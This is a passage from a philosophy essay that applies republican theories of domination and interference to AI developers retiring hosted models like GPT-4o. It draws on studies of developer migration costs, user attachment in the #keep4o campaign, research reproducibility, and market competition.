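Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that the real complaint about having a master is about being another person's inferior. His main criticism of republicans is that they misdescribe this complaint. As Pettit (2026) presents Kolodny's view, inferiority arises only between individual human beings in a real relationship. It also has to show in how they think or act, with the stronger person using or welcoming their power or the weaker person submitting to it. It is less objectionable when the relationship is brief, covers little of a person's life or is easy to escape.

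On Kolodny's account, users of a retired model have a much weaker complaint. Kolodny considers it a category mistake to rank a person below an organization, so users cannot complain that they are inferior to the company. They might instead complain that they are inferior to the executives who decide to retire the model, just as Kolodny allows that citizens can be inferior to the officials who run a state. But a chatbot subscription covers a limited part of life, and many subscribers can leave easily.

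Pettit responds that domination and inferiority are different complaints, and that someone can have one without the other. He illustrates this with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. If Torvald had only goodwill toward Nora and regretted the power the law gave him, she might no longer be his inferior in Kolodny's sense, but she would still depend on his goodwill until the law changed. Similarly, a developer that treated its users with great respect could still retire the model they relied on.

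Pettit's reply shows that the two complaints are distinct, but not how serious domination is when inferiority is absent. The example of the kindly master cannot settle that question because slavery is wrong for many reasons at once. Pettit himself quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined." People who react strongly to the example may therefore be reacting to the unchecked power and also to the master's ownership of a human being or the slave's low status, neither of which is part of a chatbot subscription.

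An employer who can fire staff at will is a better comparison than a slaveholder. Like users of a hosted model, employees enter the arrangement voluntarily and can leave, though they lose something by leaving. Many people think such employers have too much power, but that judgment is weaker and more controversial than the one about slavery, so the comparison probably gives weaker support to the argument about retired models.

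### Republican writing on digital power

Recent republican work on technology mostly concerns how companies influence people. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that the algorithms behind advertising and social media dominate their users because they can shape what people do and think, while users cannot hold the companies accountable. In one of Hamilton's examples, a man shops online for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted ads do not give away the surprise. He has changed his behavior even though no ad has interfered with his plans.

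Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, examines the relationship between those who develop or deploy AI systems and the people those systems affect. Following the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, Maas holds that one party depends on another when it needs the other's action or resource to reach a goal. The main example is an algorithm that helps a bank decide who gets a loan. Applicants depend on the people who built and run the system, and may be unable to hold anyone accountable because its workings are opaque.

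Following Lovett, Maas argues that the degree of domination depends on whether loan applicants can use a different system, how far the developers' power reaches and how much accountability there is. An applicant with several banks to choose from is less dependent than one with a single bank. These criteria apply to retired models with little change, although the user is harmed by losing the system rather than by a decision made with its help.

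Hoeksema notes that digital platforms can exclude users as well as change their algorithms, and describes how Twitter briefly banned several journalists under Elon Musk's ownership. Excluding users is closer to withdrawing a model than changing an algorithm is, but a ban cuts off particular people, while retirement affects every user of the service.

Hoeksema also responds to the objection that people who dislike a platform can simply leave. Leaving may cut them off from their audience and their sources of news, and they may overestimate how much they would lose by leaving. Hoeksema accepts that users of X (formerly Twitter) are not at the platform's mercy, but argues that many small powers can add up to a serious one. This idea, known as "micro-domination," comes partly from work on disabled people who depend on others for many small daily decisions. It fits gradual changes to AI models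 better than their retirement. A slight change in tone or a stricter filter may not be worth protesting, even if a year of such changes leaves users with a very different model.

In July 2025, Musk's AI company, xAI, changed the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, which then posted antisemitic messages. In *Grok, Is This True?*, Kreuder (2025) argues that people who rely on chatbots depend on the preferences of the owners, who could change the answers at any moment. This is true even if the owners never mislead anyone. Like Hamilton, Kreuder is concerned with influence over what users believe. Users may not notice that influence, but they would almost certainly notice if a model they use every day disappeared.

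Kreuder also gives an example that is closer to withdrawal. A student can afford medical school only because a rich uncle pays the tuition. The uncle is capricious and vengeful, and could stop paying if the student did something he disliked. Even if he never stops paying, the student's education depends on his preferences.

Users of a hosted model, like the student, depend on someone else to keep providing something they need. But the uncle can use the threat of withdrawal to influence how the student lives, and a developer usually lacks that kind of control. Because retirement does not single anyone out, users don't have to please the developer to keep the model, and doing so would not help them keep it.

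## Reliance and the cost of replacing a model

The republican argument starts from the premise that some users would lose a great deal by leaving a hosted model for the best alternative. Retirements provide evidence about this premise because they force every user to leave. Moving most software to a new model takes a few changed lines of code. Replacing a model is much harder for some fine-tuned systems, for people attached to a particular model, and for researchers who need to repeat an experiment exactly.

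Reliance on a model is practical when a company has built software or working habits around it, relational when it gives a person companionship or emotional support, and scientific when researchers need the same model again to repeat an experiment or compare new results with old ones. In each case, users can take only some of what they had with the old model to a new one.

| Reliance | Moves easily | Moves with work | Does not move |
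|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | Documents, training examples | Prompts, tests, fine-tuning (by training again) | Fine-tuned weights, the model's exact style |
| Relational | Saved conversations, a written description of the persona | A similar manner of speaking | The model that produced the responses |
| Scientific | Prompts, data, saved outputs | The same experiment on a different model | The chance to ask the original model anything new |

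### Software that has to change models

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) measured how much code developers change when a model retires. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that replaced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and matched them to the companies' official retirement dates. More than 3,900 of the changes involved models that had shut down by the time of the study.

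| Type of program | Changes | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Looks up documents for the model | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

Replacing the model took little work for most programs. Fine-tuned programs needed the most work because developers had to repeat the fine-tuning on the new model. However, the figure of 693 lines comes from only 62 changes. In a smaller sample that two people checked by hand, the medians for the three heavier types ranged from 224 to 411 lines.

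Kim also estimates that 82% of replacements came after the old model had shut down. Some of the affected programs were probably no longer in use, but in the hand-checked sample, 40% of the late changes repaired a live service. One app for identifying animal breeds had handled the resulting error by returning "Golden Retriever" every time.

Developers with more notice were late less often. After Anthropic gave 60 days' notice for Claude 3 Haiku, 86% of the changes came late, compared with 14% after OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API. The comparison is imperfect because the Assistants API was a tool for building chatbots rather than a model, and leaving it meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan. Much of the damage from late changes came from poor timing, so it is a weak measure of how hard the model was to replace.

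Kim could see only public projects whose developers completed the change and named the old model. The figures leave out developers who gave up because the change was too difficult, so they probably understate the highest costs.

### Checking that the new model works

Counting lines of code leaves out the work of finding and testing a suitable replacement. Casey, Roberts and colleagues describe in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) how their employer, the business software company Verint, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers questions for call-center staff. The service handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. The team tested eleven models and rejected some because they didn't follow the required output format, answered too slowly or showed no clear improvement in accuracy.

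Verint's main choice was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The team estimated that Qwen3-32B answered Verint's own test questions correctly about 10 percentage points more often than Claude 3 Haiku, with a 90% interval of 4 to 16 points. It was also cheaper and faster. For a second model that Verint adopted, the team tried rewriting the old prompt by hand and with automated tools, but no version was clearly better than the original.

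Verint therefore gained quality by replacing Claude 3 Haiku, but the switch required testing, including grading answers by hand, and Verint expects to do this work again. The team reports that such replacements happen roughly every 12 months and affect every product built on the retiring model. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models. A small company may not have anyone to do this testing.

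Small differences between models can also break software that depends on exact output. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) tested their company Tursio's search product, which turns ordinary questions into database queries. Prompts written for an early version of GPT-4 passed 98% of the company's tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5. In one type of failure, GPT-4.1 did not sort results by date for questions about a trend "over time." After the team rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. Tursio had refined the old prompts until the original model passed every test, so the initial drop does not show that the newer models were worse.

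A model that is better on average can still be worse at particular tasks. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 test questions, 50 times each. They counted a change in a question's success rate as reliable only if it was at least 20 percentage points and unlikely to be due to chance. In all nine comparisons, success rates rose reliably on some questions and fell reliably on others. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but the newer model did reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions.

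Some of these losses matter only to certain users. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following instructions under strict marking, but the gap almost disappeared when Xu and Wu ignored minor formatting differences. Those differences might not matter to a person reading the answer, but they could cause a program that expects an exact format to fail.

OpenAI's coding tool can make the code changes needed to switch models, and 43% of the changes in Kim's data credited an AI coding assistant. Such tools reduce the work of rewriting code, but someone still has to decide whether the new model's output is good enough. OpenAI advises developers to run typical requests through both models and compare the results before switching. Few developers seem to evaluate the output systematically, since only 4.5% of the change descriptions in Kim's data mentioned a set of tests for it.

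That decision is hardest in creative work, where no test can settle whether two styles match. In a forum post titled *Gpt-image-1 deprecation may break the visual identity of my game project*, a developer working alone on an online card game wrote that one OpenAI image model had set the look of all its monsters. *Please reconsider the deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro API* is a post by another independent developer, who was using Google's model to write a Japanese-style horror game. The developer could not reproduce its vocabulary and tension with other models, and was rushing to finish the script before the shutdown. These are individual accounts from people who wanted the companies to change their minds, but it is plausible that both developers, though they could keep their existing work, would struggle to make more that matched it.

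### Attachment to one model

People who use a chatbot for company can usually save their conversations and show them to another model. Whether this preserves the companion depends partly on what they think it is. Jaime Banks (2024) studied users of Soulmate AI, a companion app that shut down, and found that they described the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) recounts that some users tried to "reincarnate" the companion on another service because they felt it could move. Others felt that it belonged to that one app and grieved for it as if it had died.

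Many of the GPT-4o users Lai studied took the second view. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A forum post titled *GPT4o* describes an app its author built to give the model a lasting memory, which should have made switching models easier. But the user wanted the version then available and considered the older snapshots "clearly not the same." *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint* goes further and identifies a persona called Fénylépő with a single API name, "chatgpt-4o-latest."

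Someone who believes that no alternative contains their companion would lose everything they valued in the relationship by switching. One can accept that this loss is real while doubting that a persona's identity is tied to a set of weights. Wu reports that Luo and Chen Ying Claude (2026) call the discontinuation of a model "dispossession" and argue that existing law and ethics do not deal adequately with what it disrupts. The word implies that users had a claim to the model, which evidence of grief alone cannot establish.

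Researchers were able to study such reactions as they happened when GPT-4o was first removed, in August 2025. Lai analyzed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the #keep4o hashtag between August 6 and 14. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described practical dependence on it. Since 6% did both, roughly two-thirds of the posts expressed neither. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the sample is narrower than the number of posts suggests.

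Lai found that some users objected to having the decision made for them as well as to losing the model. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% against 15%), but were not significantly more likely to express grief. Lai identified both kinds of language by searching for set phrases. Complaints about choice and claims about rights are close in meaning, so their overlap is not surprising.

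The reaction also varied by language. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected 150 posts from the first 48 hours, mostly from X, and found emotional attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. The study did not measure those attitudes, and the people who post about a chatbot may differ between the two languages in other ways, so it cannot test this explanation. It does suggest that English posts alone would give an incomplete picture of the backlash.

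### What the #keep4o posts show

Wu's study, the largest of the campaign, covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Posting surged when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025 and peaked around the model's final removal from ChatGPT in February 2026. Wu used a language model to classify the reasons and demands in the posts. About 40% of the posts with clear enough content included a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to changes, with up to two reasons counted per post.

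| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and continuity of the relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style and quality of responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social and ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized help and a shared working history | 11% |

The first two reasons often appeared together. Of the posts that praised GPT-4o's style, 42% also mentioned trust or the relationship, so for many users the model's manner seems to have been part of the attachment. Wu found that only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives, such as other services or older versions. Lai also found few accounts of people moving to another model. But users who had moved without much trouble would have had little reason to post under the hashtag.

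Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to be more accountable, for instance by explaining its decisions, and 42% called for access to GPT-4o. About 21% objected to interventions in the model's behavior, such as the router, and 20% wanted more control over which model they used. Only 3.5% asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently, and 1.1% sought compensation or another specific remedy. A large part of the campaign was therefore about how OpenAI made and explained its decisions. Such complaints are poor evidence of how much users lose by switching, because someone can object to a company's conduct without losing much.

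Small differences between these percentages mean little. Wu tested the reliability of the sorting for reasons, using 200 posts, five language models and one human reader. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the human's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the six main reasons. Wu has not yet tested the sorting for demands, so the order of accountability and access could change.

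The posts also come from people who chose to join a public campaign. They show what committed supporters said about GPT-4o, but not how common those views were among its users.

### Whether the newer models were less empathetic

Many GPT-4o supporters complained that its successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They scripted the user's messages for 14 emotionally difficult conversations, including one with a grieving person and one with a teenager who had self-harmed, and ran each conversation five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5 mini. An automated tool scored all 2,100 responses.

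The average empathy scores were 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5 mini, and the differences were not statistically significant. But GPT-5 mini was better than GPT-4o at recognizing a crisis and worse at avoiding unsafe advice.

These results are weak evidence that users were wrong about what they had lost. Keeman and Keeman used their own company's scoring tool and did not compare its scores with human ratings. They also tested the models through the API, with a short instruction to be warm and supportive, whereas the protesters used ChatGPT. GPT-5 mini is smaller than GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI presented as improvements on GPT-4o's style. All three averages were close to 9, so the scale may not have distinguished well between good responses.

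Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent and that users remembered its best moments. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's, and users were not as devoted to it. They attribute this to few people using o4-mini for conversation, which is possible but untested.

Even a perfect measure of empathy would not capture everything users lost. People who had spent a year with GPT-4o may have valued its particular humor, phrasing or habits, which an equally empathetic model might not share. The test is more relevant to users who wanted emotional support in general, since it gives some reason to think a newer model could provide it. Whether GPT-4o encouraged unhealthy attachment is a separate question.

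### Research that nobody can repeat

Researchers were dealing with retirements well before GPT-4o. In 2023, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex, an early model for writing code, within a week. The experiment reported in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), in which people used the model, was then half finished. OpenAI delayed the withdrawal after protests, which saved the study, but the paper advises other researchers not to use proprietary models. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) reported that the loss of one Codex version had made earlier research, including work by the same researchers, hard to reproduce.

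Many research papers on language technology have used models that developers later retired. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers from the field's main archive and found 20,575 that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 72% of those papers had used at least one version that its developer had since deprecated, and 34% had used one that had shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used had shut down. The shutdown figures have almost certainly risen since then, because OpenAI shut down GPT-4 in October and 6,513 of the papers had used it.

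Medical research has a similar problem. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, identified 8,931 uses of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In 42% of cases, the model had been retired by the time the paper appeared or was due to be retired within two years. Only 3% involved a model that had already been retired at publication. The 42% figure is now too low because they treated GPT-4o, the second most common model in their data, as having no retirement date, and OpenAI has since set one.

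Researchers also make their studies hard to reproduce when they don't report which version of a model they used. Dong and colleagues found that only 14% of mentions of closed models gave the exact snapshot. Without it, other researchers could not be sure of using the same version even while it was available. Dong and colleagues also cite Angermeir and colleagues, who could not fully reproduce any of 85 studies that relied on OpenAI models, for several reasons that included retired models.

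Hosts can withdraw models within weeks of a study testing them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of its 15 models had already been withdrawn by their host when the team checked. Four of the eight models in the main results were gone about a month after the team tested them. One was Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. The paper says that reviewers can no longer query it through the host, but they could still run it themselves.

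How much a retirement matters depends on what the researchers claimed. If a paper proposes a general method for finding bugs with language models, testing it on newer models may be more informative than repeating the original experiment. But a claim about how GPT-4 behaved in 2023 can only be tested on GPT-4. Saved outputs can help in both cases. Xu and Wu published every response they collected, so others can check or change the scoring after the models are retired, but nobody will be able to ask those models new questions.

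Researchers may lose very little when a model they used is retired, since their paper is already published. The retirement mostly affects readers who want to check the result or build on it, and they may never have used the model themselves. Research on retirements has this problem too. Wu sorted the #keep4o posts with GPT-4o mini, and Wolfrath and colleagues used a GPT-4o snapshot to find model names. OpenAI plans to shut down both models in January 2027.

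### Who faces high costs

Most users of a retired model seem to move on. Even allowing for the flaws in OpenAI's usage figure, GPT-4o accounted for very little of ChatGPT's use by January 2026. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study are few even compared with the lower published estimate of GPT-4o's remaining users, about 100,000.

Many people may also rely on a kind of service rather than on one model. Someone who uses ChatGPT to edit emails needs a competent model and may not notice which one responds. Kim's data suggests that many developers are in a similar position. Among those who named a replacement, most stayed with the company that had retired their model, and only 8% switched to a different one. Those who stayed may have been satisfied with the successor, or may have thought that other companies would treat them no better.

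Users can also become attached to a model's successor. In 2026 a ChatGPT user posted *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT*, asking OpenAI to preserve the personality of GPT-5.1, one of GPT-4o's successors. The loss of a model may therefore be less permanent than it feels at the time, but the same person may then go through another loss a year later.

The existing studies cannot show how long the harm lasts. Naito's data covers two days, Lai's covers nine, and Wu's ends about six weeks after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. None followed individual users to find out whether they adapted, stopped using chatbots or were still unhappy months later. Continued use of ChatGPT does not show that the harm has ended, because people can keep using a service that has become worse for them.

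On this evidence, replacing a model is easy for casual users and for most companies whose software only sends prompts. It is much harder for companies with fine-tuned models or strict requirements for exact output, especially if they have no staff to test a replacement. An artist or writer who needs a consistent style can find it hard to switch in the middle of a project but have almost no difficulty after finishing it. Switching is also hard for researchers who are partway through an experiment or need to check a claim about a particular model.

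The people most dependent on a single model are probably those who see it as a companion that cannot exist anywhere else. A company can pay for testing and a researcher can save outputs, but these users cannot prepare in these ways because they want to keep talking to the model. The first premise therefore holds for some users, though nobody has measured how many.

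## Interference, ownership and the freedom to use another model

The second premise of the republican argument is that the developer can end access to a model and that doing so interferes with users' choices. Nobody disputes that the developer can end access. It is harder to show that this is interference, because a company that stops providing its own service seems only to have stopped helping. Some users lose a great deal when a model disappears, but people can suffer a loss without anyone interfering with them.

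### The withheld-benefit objection

A developer can argue that retiring a model does not interfere with its users. The developer built the model, paid to run it and never owed anyone access, so on this view users are back where they were before the release. Similarly, when a café closes, its regulars lose a place they enjoyed, but hardly anyone would say that the owner had interfered with them, because the owner only stopped providing an option they did not have before it opened.

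In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) defends a strong version of this view. He adapts a condition from John Locke, under which people may make an unowned thing their permanent property only if this does not leave those who can no longer use it worse off. A medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and sells it only on their own terms meets the condition. Patients who cannot get the drug are no worse off than if the researcher had never made it, and anyone else can still buy the chemicals.

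The chips needed to train a large model are much scarcer than common chemicals, but several companies have trained strong models, so OpenAI did not prevent others from building theirs when it built GPT-4o. On Nozick's theory, OpenAI could probably have kept GPT-4o to itself from the start. But it doesn't follow that OpenAI could offer the model, encourage people to build on it and then withdraw it without making them worse off.

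Kolodny's narrower definition of interference, which depends on what people are entitled to, also favors developers. Pettit calls it "not very different" from his own, but the difference is large for retired models, because Pettit's definition does not depend on whether the person was entitled to the option.

A developer could still object on Pettit's own terms. Pettit describes options as possibilities that are up to the person choosing, and using GPT-4o was never entirely up to the user. Users only had the option of using it for as long as OpenAI offered it. Republicans can answer that this restates the complaint, since an employee who can be fired at will also has a job only for as long as the boss likes. But in Pettit's example, the boss can fire the employee for speaking out about politics, and so can punish a choice that belongs to the employee. A developer that retires a model for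 everyone isn't punishing anyone's choices. Users therefore need another reason to think that ending access is more than a refusal to help.

### Worse off than what?

Whether retirement makes users worse off depends on the baseline it is compared with. In *Market Freedom as Antipower*, Taylor (2013) quotes an early essay in which Pettit defined interference as a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices and added that "context fixes the baseline." That leaves several possible baselines.

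| Baseline | Does retirement leave the user worse off? | Problem with this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Life before the model existed | Rarely | A company could encourage any amount of reliance and then walk away |
| The day before retirement | Yes, if the user valued the model | Every café that closes would interfere with its regulars |
| What the user is entitled to | Only if the user has a claim to the model | People disagree about what users are entitled to |
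| What the user would have done with fair warning | Sometimes | People disagree about how much warning is fair |

The last baseline handles most cases best. Suppose an artist spends a year using an image model to draw half the characters for a game, and the model's developer then withdraws it at two weeks' notice. With fair warning, the artist would have finished sooner or chosen a different model. The artist is better off than if image models did not exist, but worse off than if the developer had been open about its plans.

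OpenAI sold fine-tuning and invited people to build custom GPTs, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal of GPT-4o. Users who arranged their work or habits around such offers have a stronger complaint than a café regular who rents an apartment next door, because the café did nothing to encourage the move.

Developers now publish retirement dates and retire models often, so a business that builds on a new model in December 2026 can expect to replace it within a year or two. ChatGPT users had no deprecation period when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025. The same kind of retirement could therefore leave those users worse off than they would have been with fair warning, but not a business that already expected it.

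However, the baseline cannot depend only on what companies tell users to expect. If it did, a developer could make every withdrawal fair by announcing that any model could be withdrawn at any time. Someone has to judge how much warning users can reasonably demand, and that is partly a moral judgment. This is awkward for Pettit, who wants "domination" to describe a fact about power without relying on a prior moral judgment.

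Developers might also argue that they do not intend to make anyone worse off. Hamilton gives the example of a passenger who takes a seat on the Metro without knowing that it is the favorite of someone who boards later, and so accidentally frustrates that person's plans. A developer usually retires a model to free up chips or staff rather than to hurt its users, but it knows that some of them will lose something. After the protests of August 2025, OpenAI must have known that some users would mind losing GPT-4o. Retirement is therefore closer to taking a seat while knowing that someone else wants it.

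### When a newer model is a different option

Retirement removes an option only if the replacement differs from the old model in a way that matters. Pettit discusses someone who wants to send a newspaper their opinion and could use either a letter or an email. If the person doesn't care which, and people don't generally treat the difference as important, these are two forms of one option.

For someone who uses ChatGPT to correct spelling, GPT-4o and its successors may count as the same option, in which case OpenAI takes no option away by switching models. But for the user who said that a companion would not be himself without GPT-4o, they are different options, and offering a newer model does not restore the lost one.

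This makes interference depend partly on the user's attitudes. If someone became attached to a tiny quirk of a model, the developer would remove an option by fixing the quirk. Pettit's focus on the basic liberties limits the consequences, and he sees no need to protect people from relatively trivial penalties. A company that fixes the quirk may interfere with the person who misses it, but too slightly to concern anyone else.

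### Adapting in advance

A developer's power to retire models can affect users long before it retires one. A company may avoid fine-tuning a model because it expects to lose the result, and a researcher may choose a weaker open-weight model because others will be able to run it later. Republican political theorists often cite this kind of adjustment as a sign of domination.

But people also adapt to dangers that nobody controls. Taylor notes that people on a coast are vulnerable to hurricanes, but not in the republican sense, although a hurricane might leave them dependent on a monopolist who sells supplies. A business that keeps its prompts easy to move may simply be prudent, like a homeowner who buys storm shutters. Unlike a hurricane, though, a retirement is a decision, and the people who make it could be asked to justify or change it.

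Users of a hosted model have little reason to flatter its developer as a slave might flatter a master, and the #keep4o campaigners criticized OpenAI loudly.

This argument also has a logical limit, because users' precautions can show that they take the developer's power seriously but not that using it would be interference. If a café owner does not interfere with customers by closing, then the power to close is not a power to interfere, however carefully the regulars plan for it. The argument therefore still needs a fair baseline for judging what counts as interference.

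### A café, a landlord and a medicine

Changing one feature of a case at a time helps to show what makes ending a service count as interference. Three familiar cases differ in how much the provider encouraged people to rely on the service, whether those people have substitutes, and how important their need is.

| Case | Encouraged reliance | Substitutes | Importance of the need |
|---|---|---|---|
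| A café closes | Little | Usually many | Low |
| A landlord ends a lease | Considerable | Depends on the local market | High |
| A sole supplier stops selling a medicine | Often considerable | None | May be a matter of life and death |

The ordinary café is an easy case, but the verdict can change if the owner has encouraged people to rely on it. If the owner persuades a chess club to give up its own hall and meet at the café, then closes the following week, the club is worse off than if the owner had never made the offer. This is true even though coffee is no more important than before and there may be other cafés nearby. The harm is small, however, if the club can easily find another room.

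A landlord owns the apartment and can have good reasons to want it back. But the tenant has arranged work, school and friendships around living there, as the landlord could have foreseen. Evicting the tenant overnight would leave them worse off than a lease with a fair notice period would. If there are many similar apartments nearby, the tenant needs less protection, because moving is easier and the landlord has less power.

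The medicine is the hardest case. If the supplier has never sold the drug to anyone, Nozick's argument has some force, since nobody is worse off than before. But if the supplier persuades patients to give up another treatment that they cannot restart, and then stops selling the drug, those patients are worse off than if they had never taken it. Because they are seriously ill and have no alternative, they are also under the supplier's power in a way that the chess club was never under the café owner's.

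Even Nozick accepts that need and scarcity can limit ownership. Someone who owns the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever they like, even if the others dried up through no fault of the owner. The owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it either. Nozick treats the drug differently because the researcher created it. But sick patients may need help as badly as thirsty travelers, and many people would think the supplier owes the patients something too.

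That duty might be a duty to rescue rather than a duty not to interfere. A doctor who refuses to treat a dying stranger may act very badly without removing any of the stranger's options. An important need therefore makes withdrawal more serious, but does not always make it interference. Encouraging people's reliance changes the baseline most clearly, while a lack of substitutes gives the supplier more power and leaves people unable to make up for the loss.

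When a model retires, most ChatGPT users are like the café customers. A business that has paid to fine-tune a model is more like the tenant, because it has invested in something it cannot take with it. People who rely on a model for companionship may feel more like the patients, because they believe nothing can replace it. But nobody has shown that they generally need that particular model the way a patient needs a medicine, and a newer model might meet some of their need for emotional support.

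### Markets as protection from power

Many republicans think competition can protect people from a powerful supplier. Adam Smith observed that a tradesman with hundreds of customers is "not absolutely dependent upon any one of them." Pettit applies similar reasoning to employment in "Freedom in the Market" (2006), which Taylor quotes. In a well-functioning labor market, workers whose employer interfered with them could find a job elsewhere, so none would be at the mercy of a particular employer.

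Taylor argues that republicans should celebrate competitive markets rather than merely accept them. A perfectly competitive market has many buyers and sellers, and anyone can leave a bad deal without loss. A seller who raises prices above the market rate loses customers, so no one has the market power to set terms at will. But if one person sells the only food in an area, customers cannot leave and the seller can dominate them.

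According to Taylor, an employer who fires a worker under competitive conditions does not arbitrarily interfere with that worker. A developer could say the same about retiring a model when users can easily get an equivalent elsewhere.

People can even choose to let someone else decide for them. Taylor's example is a diner who orders *omakase*, or chef's choice, at a sushi restaurant. The diner expects to benefit from the chef's discretion, could have eaten somewhere else, and relies on limits that both sides understand, such as that the chef should not serve a burrito. Someone who is happy for ChatGPT to pick a model is in a similar position. But subscribers who selected GPT-4o by name had not left the choice to ChatGPT, so this argument does not justify routing some of their conversations to another model.

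When an organization gets worse, people can leave or stay and try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called the first response exit and the second voice. *Exit Left* (Taylor 2016) draws on two of his claims about how they interact. The better-known claim is that exit can weaken voice. If the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the people most likely to fight for improvements. The other claim is that voice works best when leaving is a credible threat. A husband has more reason to listen to his wife if he knows she can afford to leave.

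Taylor concludes that making exit easier can at first harm the most vulnerable people and later help them. When only the better-off can leave, those who remain have fewer allies. Once exit is easy enough for everyone, even the most vulnerable can leave or threaten to. Taylor therefore wants governments to help people leave, for instance with relocation vouchers, rather than give officials wide powers to supervise employers, since officials could abuse those powers too.

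The option to leave restrains a powerful party only if leaving is legal, doesn't burden people too heavily, and harms that party. The political theorist Nien-hê Hsieh doubts that workers can rely on this option, because searching for a new job takes time and they risk unemployment. Hsieh thinks workers also need a way to contest decisions without leaving.

### Competition among AI developers

In late 2026, competition protects most people who need a capable model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer strong models, and the price of a given level of performance is falling quickly. The best open-weight models are only months behind, and several companies can host the same model. A business that sends simple prompts can usually switch quickly, so no single developer has much power over it.

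Someone who wants one particular model is in a different market from someone who wants any chatbot. Many companies sell chatbots, but only OpenAI can offer GPT-4o or license others to offer it. As Wu argues, the availability of other models does not by itself give users a viable alternative, because their established ways of working may not transfer.

Moving to another developer does not solve the problem in the long term, because other developers retire their models too. A user who becomes attached to a new Claude model will probably lose it within a year or two.

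AI companies could retire models at a similar pace without colluding, because they face similar hardware costs and customers want newer models. Taylor describes collusion among hospitals in some American cities, which cooperated to hold down nurses' wages and called the practice "wage standardization." Taylor recommends antitrust enforcement against cartels, but this would not help if AI companies had no agreement to break up.

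Developers could compete by keeping models longer. There are already signs of this, since Microsoft offers some OpenAI models after OpenAI's retirement dates. A developer might attract cautious businesses by guaranteeing several years of access. But companies will compete this way only if enough customers choose a provider for its retirement policy, and most people probably choose for quality, price or convenience.

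The threat of leaving is also weak when few people make it. The lowest published estimate of GPT-4o's remaining users was 100,000. If they had all paid $20 a month and canceled together, OpenAI would have lost $2 million a month, a small share of its subscription income. With the campaign's estimate of 800,000, the loss would have been $16 million a month, which is much harder to ignore. OpenAI knew how many subscribers used the model, so it could judge the risk better than the campaigners could.

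Hirschman wrote that voice "feeds on inelastic demand, or on the lack of opportunity for exit." The long #keep4o campaign fits this description. Protest was one of the few responses open to people who could not replace GPT-4o, while other users had little reason to keep protesting. The campaign also shows how the first half of Hirschman's theory, that exit can weaken voice, could apply to AI. As switching becomes easier for companies with large engineering teams, they have less reason to press for longer support, and small firms and attached users lose powerful allies.

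Taylor's remedy would be to make switching easier for those who find it hardest. Developers could let users export their conversations, settings and training examples in a form that other services can read. Wu cites research by Barbara Engels, who argues that without portability, the data people have already put into a platform can lock them into it. Portability would help a small business more than someone who thinks their companion exists in only one model.

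Open-weight models offer more protection to people who have not yet come to rely on a particular model. They are too late to help someone already attached to a hosted model, unless its developer releases the weights.

Taylor allows an exception where competitive conditions are very hard to create, and accepts that giving people a voice may then be the best protection. A single hosted model seems to be one of these cases, since no other company can supply GPT-4o without OpenAI's cooperation. Even a republican who strongly favors markets can therefore accept that some GPT-4o users need protection besides the freedom to leave.

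### The developer's freedom to stop

Developers have a serious claim to be free to stop serving a model, because a company should usually be able to choose its products and change its mind about them. A law requiring a company to run every model forever would severely restrict it and its employees, much as a law against closing a café would restrict the café's owner.

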